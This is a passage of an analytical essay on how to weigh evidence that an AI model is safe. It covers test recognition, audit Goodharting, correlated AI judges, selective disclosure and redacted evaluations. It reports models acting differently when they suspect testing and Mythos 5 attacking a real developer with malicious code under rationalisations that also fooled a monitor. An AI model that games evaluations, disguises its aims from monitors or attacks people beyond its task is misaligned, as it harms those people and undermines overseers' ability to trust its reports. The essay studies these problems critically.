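A model that cared about the developer would write that the attack was harmful and out of scope, and so would a model that wanted to pass an alignment test. The models' stated reasons therefore don't show which motive they had.

The size of the fall is more informative. Suppose that a newer model never attacks when it recognises the test, and otherwise attacks as often as Mythos 5, in 60% of runs. To match Opus 5's overall rate of 1%, it would have to recognise the test in about 98% of runs. To match Mythos 5.1's 0.3%, it would have to do so in 99.5%. A model that recognised the test in 80% of runs would still have attacked in 12% of them overall. Recognition can therefore explain the whole improvement only if the newer models recognised the test in almost every run, whether or not they wrote that down.

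Even if training deserves much of the credit, recognition makes the result less reassuring about real use. If Opus 5 recognised 90% of the tests and never attacked in those, its overall rate of 1% would correspond to 10% in the runs where it did not. Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs, which would normally rule out a rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, provided the runs were independent. If it recognised 90% of them, only 30 runs are informative about its behaviour when it doesn't suspect a test, and 30 clean runs rule out only rates above about 10%. (The recognition rates here are invented.)

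Rerunning the scenarios with the newer models' awareness of being tested suppressed would test the two explanations against each other. If the attacks returned, recognition would have been responsible for much of the fall in attacks. More realistic scenarios would also help, and AISI is trying to build them. Until then, several clean results from tests that the newer models can recognise share the same weakness, which caps their joint likelihood ratio.

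### Training that improves the score

A developer can make a model do well on safety tests without making it safe elsewhere. Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it. The obvious way to do this is to train on the test itself, but repeatedly adjusting the training until the model does well on the test can have the same effect.

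Suppose a developer audits 100 models, of which 20 are unsafe. The audit flags 16 of the unsafe models and none of the safe ones. Of the 84 that pass, 4 are unsafe, or about 5%. The developer then retrains the 16 that failed. Retraining fixes 8 of them but leaves the other 8 unsafe and able to pass the audit. All 100 models now pass, and 12 of them are unsafe. A reader who sees only a clean final audit should therefore ask whether the model passed the first time.

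The remedy is to keep some tests out of the training process. Anthropic says it did not train Mythos Preview directly against its alignment audits or monitors, and excluded public test sets from the training data. When an audit or real use reveals a problem, staff build a simple separate test that recreates it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source, so the original audit remains a check that nobody has optimised against.

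The separation isn't complete, because audit findings still influence later training. After internal trial use revealed bad behaviour in Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks to discourage it. It designed these tasks to differ from its evaluations and did not try to copy the situations where the behaviour had appeared. It judged the risk of Goodharting to be low.

However, an error weakened another of Anthropic's precautions, which is that it generally avoids rewarding a model for how its written reasoning looks. Such rewards could teach the model to write reassuring reasoning regardless of what it intends to do. In about 8% of the episodes in one stage of Mythos Preview's training, the software that assigned rewards had access to the reasoning. Anthropic did not know how much this mattered, but thought it might have affected the model's ability to reason opaquely or keep secrets.

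The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it connects indicators that look separate. Staff who read a model's reasoning and see no scheming are relying on that reasoning being candid. Much of the confidence that earlier models would have revealed any bad aims relies on the same assumption. If the error made all these models' reasoning less candid, the earlier models' good record is not an independent check on the latest one.

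Training may also carry over better to some kinds of test than to others. AISI resumed Mythos 5's attack from a point just before it submitted the malicious code, after adding to the summary of its earlier work up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real person and the internet was real. With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that attacking would be harmful and out of scope, but even with all 16 it continued attacking in every run. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalised less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. If so, even a hundred good answers about ethics would be weak evidence of how the model acts when stuck on a hard task.

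Mythos 5's own case for attacking also rested on many weak indicators. When asked whether the developer was real, it cited an instruction file for an AI coding assistant in the project, and a developer profile that mentioned AI tools and invited contributions, as signs of a simulation. Real developers commonly do all of these things, so each indicator had a likelihood ratio close to 1. In one answer, Mythos 5 called its conclusion "about as certain as circumstantial evidence gets". The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid justification in models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was simulated, which would have allowed the model to continue. They suspect that training had rewarded reasoning that helps to complete a task, which would explain why the arguments agreed.

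### Capability behind the scores

A model can do well on several safety benchmarks because it is generally capable. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues collected dozens of language models' scores on standard capability tests and calculated the single combined score that explained the most variation, about three quarters of it. They compared this score with the models' results on tests that researchers used to measure safety. The correlation was roughly 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and about the same for ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. It was low or negative for some other safety tests. For example, more capable models did worse on a test that rates models as less safe if they have knowledge useful for making weapons.

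Two tests that each correlate at 0.8 with capability will correlate at 0.64 with each other even if they have nothing else in common. Their agreement may then only confirm that the model is capable. An equally capable but unsafe model could also know which answers are true and which actions people consider wrong. Ren and colleagues recommended reporting how strongly a new safety test correlates with capability, and looking for tests on which a model can't improve simply by becoming more capable.

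Those correlations come from older models. Later work on capability tests still finds a dominant general factor. An Epoch AI analysis from late 2025 also found a smaller second dimension, which mostly separated Anthropic's models from others. Anthropic's models were relatively strong at autonomous tasks and weak at vision and mathematics. The analysis covered only capability tests, so it can't show how strongly current safety tests depend on the general factor.

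AISI's scenarios show that the dependence can also run the other way. As OpenAI's models became more capable, attempts to deliver malicious code rose from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and again to GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 never tried, but it mainly cited practical obstacles, so its perfect score may reflect inability more than unwillingness. Järviniemi and colleagues think such a model might attack more often where attacking is easier.

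Low capability could also account for several of the ten findings. Whatever its aims, a weak model would fail the concealment tasks and cause few serious incidents, and staff would conclude that it could not do a researcher's job. Those results are good evidence that the present model is safe, because a model that cannot do much harm is safe even if its aims are bad. But they all depend on the model's low capability, so they could all fail to hold for a more capable successor. To find out whether a model is also unwilling to do harm, testers need tasks in which the harmful option is well within its ability.

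### AI judges that make the same mistakes

AI models now grade many safety tests, and different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions and on a task that matched job applicants to vacancies. On one leaderboard's questions, when both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong answers available, models picking at random would agree only a third of the time. Errors were more similar between models that shared a developer or architecture. They were also more similar between larger and more accurate models, even those from different developers.

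*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) measured how similar two models' mistakes were after adjusting for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' capability. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. Using a better judge could therefore reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones harder for a second judge to catch.

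For judges that answer only "safe" or "unsafe", the relevant figure is how often the second judge misses a harmful transcript that the first has missed. The 60% figure doesn't apply directly, because two such judges always agree when both are wrong. Suppose each judge misses 20% of harmful transcripts and raises no false alarms. If their errors are independent, both miss 4%, and a transcript that both clear has a likelihood ratio of 25 in favour of being harmless. If the second judge misses 60% of what the first missed, both miss 12%, and the ratio falls to about 8.

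The studies of 2026 models depend heavily on AI judges. AISI used Claude Opus 5, which was also one of the models tested, to simulate the environment in its scenarios and to classify every model's behaviour. Lynch and colleagues used GPT-5.5 as both a judge and a subject. Anthropic used Claude to search its records for misbehaviour by Claude. If Opus 5 misses a certain kind of misconduct, it will miss it in all 100 scenarios, and it may be most likely to judge that conduct reasonable in its own runs. This doesn't prove that the results are wrong, and researchers also read some of the transcripts themselves.

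An automated monitor can also inherit a mistake from the model it watches. Järviniemi and colleagues report that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. In that case, the model's explanation and the absence of a flag would have been a single piece of evidence.

Using judges from several developers should help, though less than it would if their errors were independent. Researchers could measure how much the errors overlap by giving the judges transcripts with known problems and counting how often they miss the same ones. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts that every judge cleared, since checking only the flagged ones can't reveal problems that all the judges missed.

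### People who share information

Human judgments also depend on one another. The 16 employees in Anthropic's survey worked for the same company, used the same model, and had probably heard about many of the same successes and failures. If the errors in their estimates had a correlation of 0.3, a figure chosen only for illustration, then by the formula for correlated measurements their 16 opinions would carry about as much information as 2.9 independent ones. Surveying another hundred colleagues would raise this only to about 3.3. The developer would learn more by asking people who use the model for different work, and by collecting their answers before they discuss the question.

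Internal and outside reviewers of a draft risk report both inherit any error in its measurements. Anthropic planned to show some outside reviewers the passages it had removed from the public version of its report on Mythos Preview, and to ask whether the removals were appropriate. That protects against misleading omissions from the public version, but it can't reveal observations that staff never made, or that they also left out of the internal version.

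AISI and Anthropic were in closer contact while working on the July incident. A few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, and the two groups discussed their findings as they worked. Both concluded that Mythos 5 behaved worse than the other models they compared. Their agreement should count for less than two independent conclusions, but for more than one conclusion alone, because each group ran its own analysis. They also explained the newer models' improvement differently, which suggests that each group still formed some judgments of its own. AISI is also giving METR access to the transcripts for an independent review, which will be most useful if METR can choose what to examine and run new experiments.

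### Evidence with different weaknesses

Interpretability is less independent of behavioural testing than it looks, though inspecting a model's internal activity might reveal something that its behaviour hides. A model that suspects it is being tested can avoid writing so, but may find it harder to avoid representing the suspicion internally. Heidari and colleagues had to find their signal by comparing prompts that openly stated who was asking, and then choose the layer at which it worked best. At several layers it did worse than chance, especially in one family of models. A method developed on obvious tests may miss how a model represents subtle ones. If researchers inspect a model only while it is behaving well in a test, they may never see the internal activity that would accompany bad behaviour elsewhere.

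Researchers can measure how often an audit finds a problem by running it on deliberately misaligned models, but only for the kinds of problem someone thought to plant. The same limit applies to hiding known problems among transcripts. If the team that built the models also designed the audit with those kinds in mind, success on these models would overstate how well the audit detects other kinds. To reduce this dependence, one team could build the models and another could run the audit without knowing what was planted.

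Data from real use are least affected by evaluation awareness, because the model is not being tested. They have already revealed problems that tests missed. Anthropic says the most concerning behaviour in early versions of Mythos Preview appeared during complex work inside the company rather than in its evaluations. Real use also produces situations that nobody thought to simulate.

But a clean record from real use still depends on other indicators. There are usually far too many transcripts for people to read, so developers rely on AI monitors, which may share blind spots with the AI judges used in tests. A model waiting for a better opportunity would leave a clean record in both testing and real use. Models also sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues note that OpenAI reported a simulation awareness rate of 0.76% in its own internal use, and Mythos 5 made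 this mistake in the July incident while attacking a real developer.

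## Who chooses the indicators and what is left out

The invented developer published ten favourable findings. Suppose it had twenty candidate indicators and picked ten that came out well. Each candidate comes out favourable 60% of the time if the model is safe and 40% of the time if it is unsafe, and the candidates are conditionally independent. (These figures are illustrative.)

One favourable result then has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5, and ten of them multiply the odds of safety by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. That figure is right only if the developer chose its ten indicators before seeing any results. If a reader knows only that at least ten of the twenty were favourable, the ratio is 3.6, because that would happen for 87% of safe models and 24% of unsafe ones. If the reader learns that the other ten were unfavourable, they cancel the favourable ones exactly.

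| What the reader knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the model is unsafe, starting from 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer chose the ten in advance | 58 | 0.4% |
| At least ten of twenty were favourable | 3.6 | 6.6% |
| Exactly ten of twenty were favourable | 1 | 20% |

The published findings are the same in every row, and all of them are true.

If the developer publishes every favourable result and nothing else, then k favourable results from N candidates have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to the power 2k − N. Ten from fifteen gives 7.6, while ten from twenty-five gives 0.13, which is evidence that the model is unsafe. A reader who doesn't know N can't assume that it was small. If there were either ten candidates or twenty, with equal probability, ten published results would give a ratio of only about 1.05. Even a safe model would rarely get ten favourable results out of ten,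 so the ten results suggest that there were twenty candidates. With forty candidates, 98% of unsafe models would produce at least ten favourable results.

### What to make of silence

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) describes the general problem. A "clever arguer" wants to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond. The law forbids the arguer to lie but allows them to leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, and boxes with diamonds really are more likely to have one. If the buyer takes each such remark at face value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can sell any box.

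The buyer should instead treat the remark as the observation, and ask how likely the arguer would be to mention a blue stamp, and nothing better, if the box held a diamond, and how likely if it were empty. A comment under the essay adds that people really need to know which filters are typical of doctors, lawyers and other groups whose word they rely on.

Yudkowsky's preceding essay, *The Bottom Line*, contrasts the arguer with a curious inquirer, who studies the boxes and only then writes down a probability. Different signs would have led the inquirer to a different number, so the number is evidence about where the diamond is, whereas the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of which owner paid more. A developer's risk report falls between the two. Anthropic's rating moved from "very low" to "low" when the evidence changed, but the company has a commercial interest in a low rating.

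In theory, sceptical readers can get developers to disclose unfavourable results without any power to compel them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, analysed a seller who can prove favourable facts and withhold the rest. Suppose every developer has run one safety test, the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each developer can publish its score or say nothing. If readers assume that a silent developer is average, every developer above 50 will publish. The silent ones then average 25, so those above 25 will publish too. This continues until every developer except the worst has a reason to publish, and readers can treat silence as a score of zero. Economists call this process unravelling.

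It requires readers to know that the developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops short when they don't. If only a share q of developers ran the test, a silent developer might simply have nothing to report, and those with bad scores can hide among the untested. They stay silent if their score is below the average for the whole silent group, counting the untested as 50. That cutoff works out at

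100 × √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q)).

If half the developers ran the test, those scoring below 41 don't publish their scores. The cutoff falls to 24 if 90% ran it, and to 9 if 99% did. Telling readers which tests each developer ran would therefore lead developers to publish many bad results, even if nobody required them to.

Unravelling also requires that disclosure cost nothing. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) showed that when disclosure is costly, for instance because it helps competitors, some sellers with moderately good news also keep quiet, so readers can't treat silence as proof of the worst. Unravelling also depends on readers being sceptical of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) found in laboratory experiments that people who received no information were not suspicious enough, and that senders took advantage by withholding poor results.

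Announcing good news can even make a sender look worse. Harbaugh and To (2005) studied audiences that have some information of their own about a sender's quality. Among senders with the same good news, the worst gain the most from announcing it, so an announcement can make a sender look mediocre. If a developer boasts of passing an easy honesty test, informed readers may wonder how it did on the hard one. They don't have the same reason for suspicion when a third party announces the news or a rule requires everyone to disclose it.

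### Which tests developers run and report

For AI systems, readers often can't tell whether a developer ran a test and withheld the result or never ran it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer and colleagues, 2026) examined public information on 30 AI agents and found no internal safety results for 25 of them. Some of those developers may have had good results that they didn't bother to publish, and others may have had no results. Readers are therefore in the position Dye described, where they can't distinguish a developer with a bad result from one with no result.

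Reports can also omit information that readers need to interpret a published score. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) found that only nine of 30 developers gave enough information to show how much their training data overlapped with their test questions. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers issued when they released models with 183 evaluations published later. The developers' own reporting was sparse and often superficial, and had declined on subjects such as bias and environmental impact. Outside evaluators covered those subjects more thoroughly, but they can't supply data that only the developer has.

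The clearest measurement of selective citation comes from a capability ranking rather than a safety test. Chatbot Arena scores models by having people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that some developers could privately test many variants there and publish only the score they liked. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4, and the variant behind its headline score was not the one it released to the public.

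Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the variants are all equally good. If the scores of 27 identical models differed only by normally distributed random errors, the best would on average be about two standard deviations above the models' true level. Singh and colleagues checked that chance matters in practice by submitting two identical copies of one model, which received scores 17 points apart. The leaderboard's operators disputed how much private testing had distorted the rankings. Private testing is also a sensible way to develop a product, provided readers know how many variants were tested to get the published score.

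Developers also decide which tests to run, and auditing the reported results won't reveal which tests were left out. None of Anthropic's pre-release audits had covered the kind of cybersecurity exercise in which its models attacked real organisations. That was probably an oversight rather than an attempt to avoid bad news, but it leaves the same gap in the evidence.

### Stopping at a pass and rechecking failures

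Suppose a developer repeatedly audits an unchanged model until it passes. As in the earlier example, a safe model passes each audit 90% of the time and an unsafe one 45% of the time, so one pass normally has a ratio of 2. With up to five attempts, almost all safe models and 95% of unsafe ones will pass at least once. If the developer reports only that the model passed, the ratio falls to about 1.05.

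If the developer had published every attempt, its plan for when to stop wouldn't matter. Four failures and then a pass would favour "unsafe" by more than 450 to 1, whether the developer had always intended five audits or stopped at the first success. A full record also limits how much a developer can gain by adding tests until the total looks good. If the model is unsafe and the reader uses the right likelihood ratios, the chance that the joint ratio in favour of safety reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the testing continues.

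Summaries lose this protection. *False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulated researchers who tested for a nonexistent effect after every additional observation and stopped once the result was statistically significant. A researcher who started with ten observations per group reported a false effect 22% of the time, instead of the 5% the test was supposed to allow.

Selection can also occur after testing, when developers examine unwelcome results more closely than welcome ones. For example, Anthropic followed up only with survey participants whose answers implied more risk. Double-checking unwelcome results is reasonable because some apparent failures are mistakes, but its value depends on how well the second check distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones.

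Take the same audit, and suppose the developer reviews every failure but no passes. If the review overturns half the failures whether or not the model is safe, safe models end up passing 95% of the time and unsafe ones 72.5%, so the ratio for a pass drops from 2 to 1.3. Suppose instead that the review is a good one, which overturns 80% of safe models' failures and only 10% of unsafe models'. A pass is then worth almost as much as before, and a failure that survives the review favours "unsafe" by about 25 to 1 instead of 5.5. (These figures are invented too.)

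*Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) recommends that researchers avoid uneven scrutiny by hiding the real results from themselves until they have finished looking for errors and chosen their methods. They can do this by, for instance, adding a secret number to the data. A safety team could do something similar by having staff check test runs for faults before they learn which runs the model passed.

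### What METR saw and could not publish

When text is redacted, readers at least know that something is missing. In August 2026, METR began to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on internal data and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

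METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR says the evidence it could not describe included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

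The main evidence left in public was a trend in AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. METR estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fitted about equally well. An author could have reported slow progress or a surge by picking a number near the bottom or top of that range. METR published the whole range, so readers could see how much the estimate depended on the choice of analysis.

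The missing evidence seems to have pointed towards faster progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) describes it as evidence for the acceleration, and adds that Anthropic also redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the continuing speed-up to AI. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads METR as implying that it had a stronger case than it was allowed to publish.

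Readers therefore have METR's verdict but not most of the evidence behind it. The strength of that verdict as evidence depends on how reliable METR is. If METR would report a doubling 80% of the time when there was one and 20% of the time when there wasn't, its report has a likelihood ratio of 4, however strong the redacted data are. The data, if published, might have proved much stronger evidence than that, or weaker. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its own team was not unanimous, so other researchers might well have read it differently.

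Anthropic's reason for the redactions has some merit. Methods that speed up its research could also speed up its rivals', which many people who worry about AI risk wouldn't want. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even if the redactions were justified, they leave readers with less evidence, and readers can't tell from a commercial reason which way the missing evidence points.

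### A threshold at a factor of two

The public can compare part of what Anthropic published with what it kept private. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's finding that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

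The public sentence was consistent with the company's central estimate, but it was misleading. Two is also the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and a reader can't tell from "not yet" whether the company is far below that threshold or almost at it.

Applying the threshold involves choosing a baseline. In Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Cotra reads METR's assessment as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it, but Anthropic told investors in early November only that it "may imminently meet" it. The choice of baseline could explain such a difference. METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the right baseline were 25% faster than the one METR used, a twofold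 speedup would shrink to 1.6-fold.

Developers can also revise a threshold. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August report defined its thresholds in more detail. The one for novel biological weapons now depends only on whether a model could substitute for scarce human expertise, which leaves out other ways a model might help. Mowshowitz thinks this is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. If any leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, he expects the developer would change the threshold or find another reason to disregard the crossing. He also expects developers to act on an obvious danger that no threshold covers.

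If a developer moves a threshold whenever a model reaches it, staying below the threshold is no evidence of safety, because safe and unsafe models will both end up below it. Not every revision is suspect, though, because, as Mowshowitz says, a developer that can never relax its rules has to write lenient ones from the start. Readers can guard against the worst cases by asking how the model would have done under the old definition, which a developer could state in a sentence with each change.

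### When weak arguments lower confidence

After reading the August report's arguments about misalignment, Mowshowitz was slightly less confident that the risk was low. He assumed that Anthropic had presented the best arguments it could find. He had expected stronger ones, and if those would have reassured him, he should be more worried without them.

How much it should worry him depends on what a capable and motivated author would have found if the claim were true. The table gives two invented cases. In the first, the question is tractable, so experts can usually find a strong argument for a safe model. In the second, strong arguments are scarce even when the model is safe.

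| What the author produces | Tractable question: safe / unsafe | Hard question: safe / unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A strong argument | 70% / 20% | 10% / 2% |
| Only weak arguments | 28% / 60% | 80% / 60% |
| No argument worth publishing | 2% / 20% | 10% / 38% |

On the tractable question, a report with only weak arguments has a likelihood ratio of 0.28 / 0.60, or 0.47. A reader who was 80% sure that the model was safe should drop to about 65%. On the hard question, the same report has a ratio of 1.33, so the same reader should rise to about 84%. Each weak argument could favour safety on its own in both cases, but on the tractable question the lack of a strong argument outweighs them.

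Questions about a model's hidden aims look more like the second case, since nobody yet has a method that would produce a strong argument even for a well-behaved model. This limits how far Mowshowitz's reasoning applies. But some of the arguments that disappointed him concern more tractable questions, such as whether Anthropic could stop a model from copying itself out of the company's systems. A developer with good control over its own computers should be able to make a strong argument that it could, so a weak one is more worrying.

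The inference also fails if the author had better arguments but couldn't publish them. The public August report was redacted, so its arguments may have been only the best that Anthropic was willing to release. However, METR's reviewers worked from the internal version of the misalignment argument and still found it far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, so the redactions probably don't explain most of its weakness.

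A third requirement is that the author was really trying to persuade. Anthropic's report also contained a good deal that made the company look bad, and Mowshowitz found it moderately reassuring overall, provided that the company wasn't leaving out the worst. He had expected mistakes at least as serious as those described, and hadn't expected the company to disclose them all. The report therefore lowered his confidence in one claim but raised his opinion of the company. These reactions are compatible because an author who volunteers damaging facts is less likely to be hiding others, which makes the favourable findings more trustworthy. The author's candour also makes it more likely that the weak arguments were the best available.

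Mowshowitz's confidence fell because he had expected better arguments. Readers who expected weak ones had already taken that into account, so they should hardly change their views.

### Publishing evidence instead of judgments

The most direct remedy is to publish the indicators themselves, as Cotra urged in September 2026. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions.

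Cotra expects three benefits. Competitors could learn more from each other about how to train and monitor models. They rarely share detailed information in private, for social and legal reasons, so they mostly rely on public documents, which are seldom detailed enough to copy. Scientists outside the companies could help set standards. Their incentives differ from those of company employees, because a catastrophe would harm them but they gain much less from rapid progress. And a developer would find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator, because readers could check the evaluator's work.

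Complete transparency isn't possible, as Cotra acknowledges, because investigators have limited time and companies are entitled to keep some secrets. METR's report on the Hugging Face attack described its methods but did not include the prompts or code it used. METR's assessment of acceleration, which came six weeks after Cotra's essay, was much less transparent, and METR could not prevent this.

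A developer that can't publish a result could still publish how many results it withheld and how many of those were unfavourable. These counts would give away very little, but they are some of the most useful information. In the example of the twenty indicators, learning that ten results were unfavourable lowers the ratio from 58 to 1, even if the reader doesn't know what those ten tests were.

### Lists, standards and investigators

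A developer can rule out much of this selection by naming its indicators before it sees any results. Medicine offers some evidence that this works. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined large publicly funded trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register that outcome in advance. Other things about the trials may have changed too, but it is unlikely that the treatments became that much less effective.

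Registration does little if nobody compares the published results with the plan. Goldacre and colleagues' COMPare project checked 67 trials in leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly. Reports of the other trials omitted more than 350 prespecified outcomes in total and added about as many new ones without disclosing the change.

A fixed list also suits AI less well than it suits medicine. Tests become too easy within months, and nobody had thought to test for some of the worst failures of 2026. A developer should therefore be free to add indicators later, provided that it labels them as additions and still reports everything on the original list. A developer that knew the list in advance could train its models to do well on it, so an outside body could keep some tests secret until the model is finished.

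A full list of the tests a developer ran would help even without a plan. Singh and colleagues proposed a version of this for Chatbot Arena that would stop developers from withdrawing scores and limit how many private variants each could try. For a safety report, it is hard to define what counts as a test. Staff try hundreds of prompts informally while building an evaluation, and a list that included them all would be useless. A workable rule might require developers to list any test whose result could have gone into the report if it had come out well.

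Reporting standards help readers interpret the tests that a report does describe. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in 2025 after consulting 23 experts, covers tests of a model's chemical and biological capabilities. Under it, developers should disclose, among other things, how a test relates to a real threat, how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability, how people perform on the same task, and what result would have changed the developer's conclusion. The last item would have exposed the main weakness of Anthropic's staff survey, whose most sceptical answer covered everything from zero to 50%. But a developer could describe every published test perfectly and still leave out the ones that went badly, so such a standard complements a full list of tests but can't replace it.

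Outside investigators can look for what the developer didn't report. METR could criticise the wording of that survey because Anthropic had given it the questions in a non-public supplement. In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine the information and share their conclusions. It also says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can still require the METR team to redact some sensitive findings.

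The developer therefore keeps some control over which indicators reach the public, and it also influences what investigators examine. Bot Mutiny reports that, halfway through METR's assessment of acceleration, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. METR had not yet reached a conclusion on that question, so Anthropic wasn't suppressing a finding, but it presumably knew the rough figures. This is close to the situation in Milgrom's analysis, in which the audience knows that the seller has the information. Some suspicion is reasonable, even though confidentiality offers an innocent explanation.

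METR took no payment for the work, but it depends on developers for access and acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises their redactions. One member of its team discussed a job with Anthropic during this period and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. An investigator would not have to worry about being invited back if it had a legal right of entry, or if a regulator, instead of the company under investigation, had to approve the redactions.

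## What evidence synthesis allows when effects cannot be pooled

Even with a complete list of a developer's tests, readers would have to combine results as different as a rate of dishonest answers, a staff survey and three months without an incident. Medical reviewers often face a milder version of this problem and have written rules for it.

When trials report comparable results, reviewers do a meta-analysis, which averages the measured effects, giving more weight to the more precise trials, and estimates the size of the effect with a margin of error. Sometimes the results are too different to average. For example, five randomised trials of self-management programmes for people with chronic lung disease all measured breathing symptoms, but two used a standard scale of breathlessness, one counted the days that patients' diaries described as mild, moderate or severe, and the other two recorded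 breathlessness and sputum in their own ways.

*Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods* (McKenzie and Brennan, 2024), a chapter of the Cochrane Handbook, the standard manual for medical reviews, accepts several reasons for not pooling effects. There may be too few studies, the reports may leave out the margin of error, or the evidence may be seriously biased. McKenzie and Brennan are less willing to accept that the studies are too diverse, because diversity causes the same problem for any other method of combining them. An AI developer has a similar problem if it says its evidence is too varied for a calculation but then relies on all of it agreeing.

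The acceptable alternatives depend on what the trials reported. McKenzie and Brennan illustrate them with invented data from 15 trials that compared midwife-led maternity care with other care and asked women how satisfied they were. In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect.

| What the trials report | Method | What reviewers can learn | Result in the example |
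| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The size of each effect | Take the median | The range of effects | Median odds ratio 1.32, middle half from 1.02 to 1.53 |
| P values and directions | Combine the P values | Whether at least one trial shows an effect | P below 0.001, from 13 trials |
| Directions only | Count them | Whether there is any evidence of an effect | 10 of 12 favourable, P = 0.039 |

The very small P value in the middle row came mostly from weaker studies. When the analysis included only the three trials at low risk of bias, the P value rose to 0.31.

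### Ten trials out of twelve

Reviewers call the count in the last row vote counting by direction of effect. They choose one result from each trial, using a rule they wrote down beforehand, and mark whether it favours midwife-led care, ignoring its size and statistical significance. Three of the 15 trials don't report a direction, so the reviewers exclude them. Of the remaining 12, ten (83%) favour midwife-led care.

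The reviewers then apply a sign test. If the kind of care made no difference, each trial would be equally likely to favour either kind, like a coin toss. The probability of ten or more heads in 12 tosses is (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096, and doubling it to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives 0.039. The 95% confidence interval for the underlying share of favourable results runs from 55% to 95%.

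This is evidence that midwife-led care had some effect in some of the trials. It doesn't show how large the effect was, since ten tiny improvements would produce the same count as ten enormous ones. A trial of 65 women also counts as much as a trial of 2,000.

A P value of 0.039 also isn't a likelihood ratio of 25 to 1 against "no effect". If a real effect makes each trial favourable with probability q, the likelihood ratio for ten favourable trials out of 12 is q¹⁰(1 − q)² / 0.5¹². That is about 4 if q is 0.6 and peaks at about 18 when q is 10/12.

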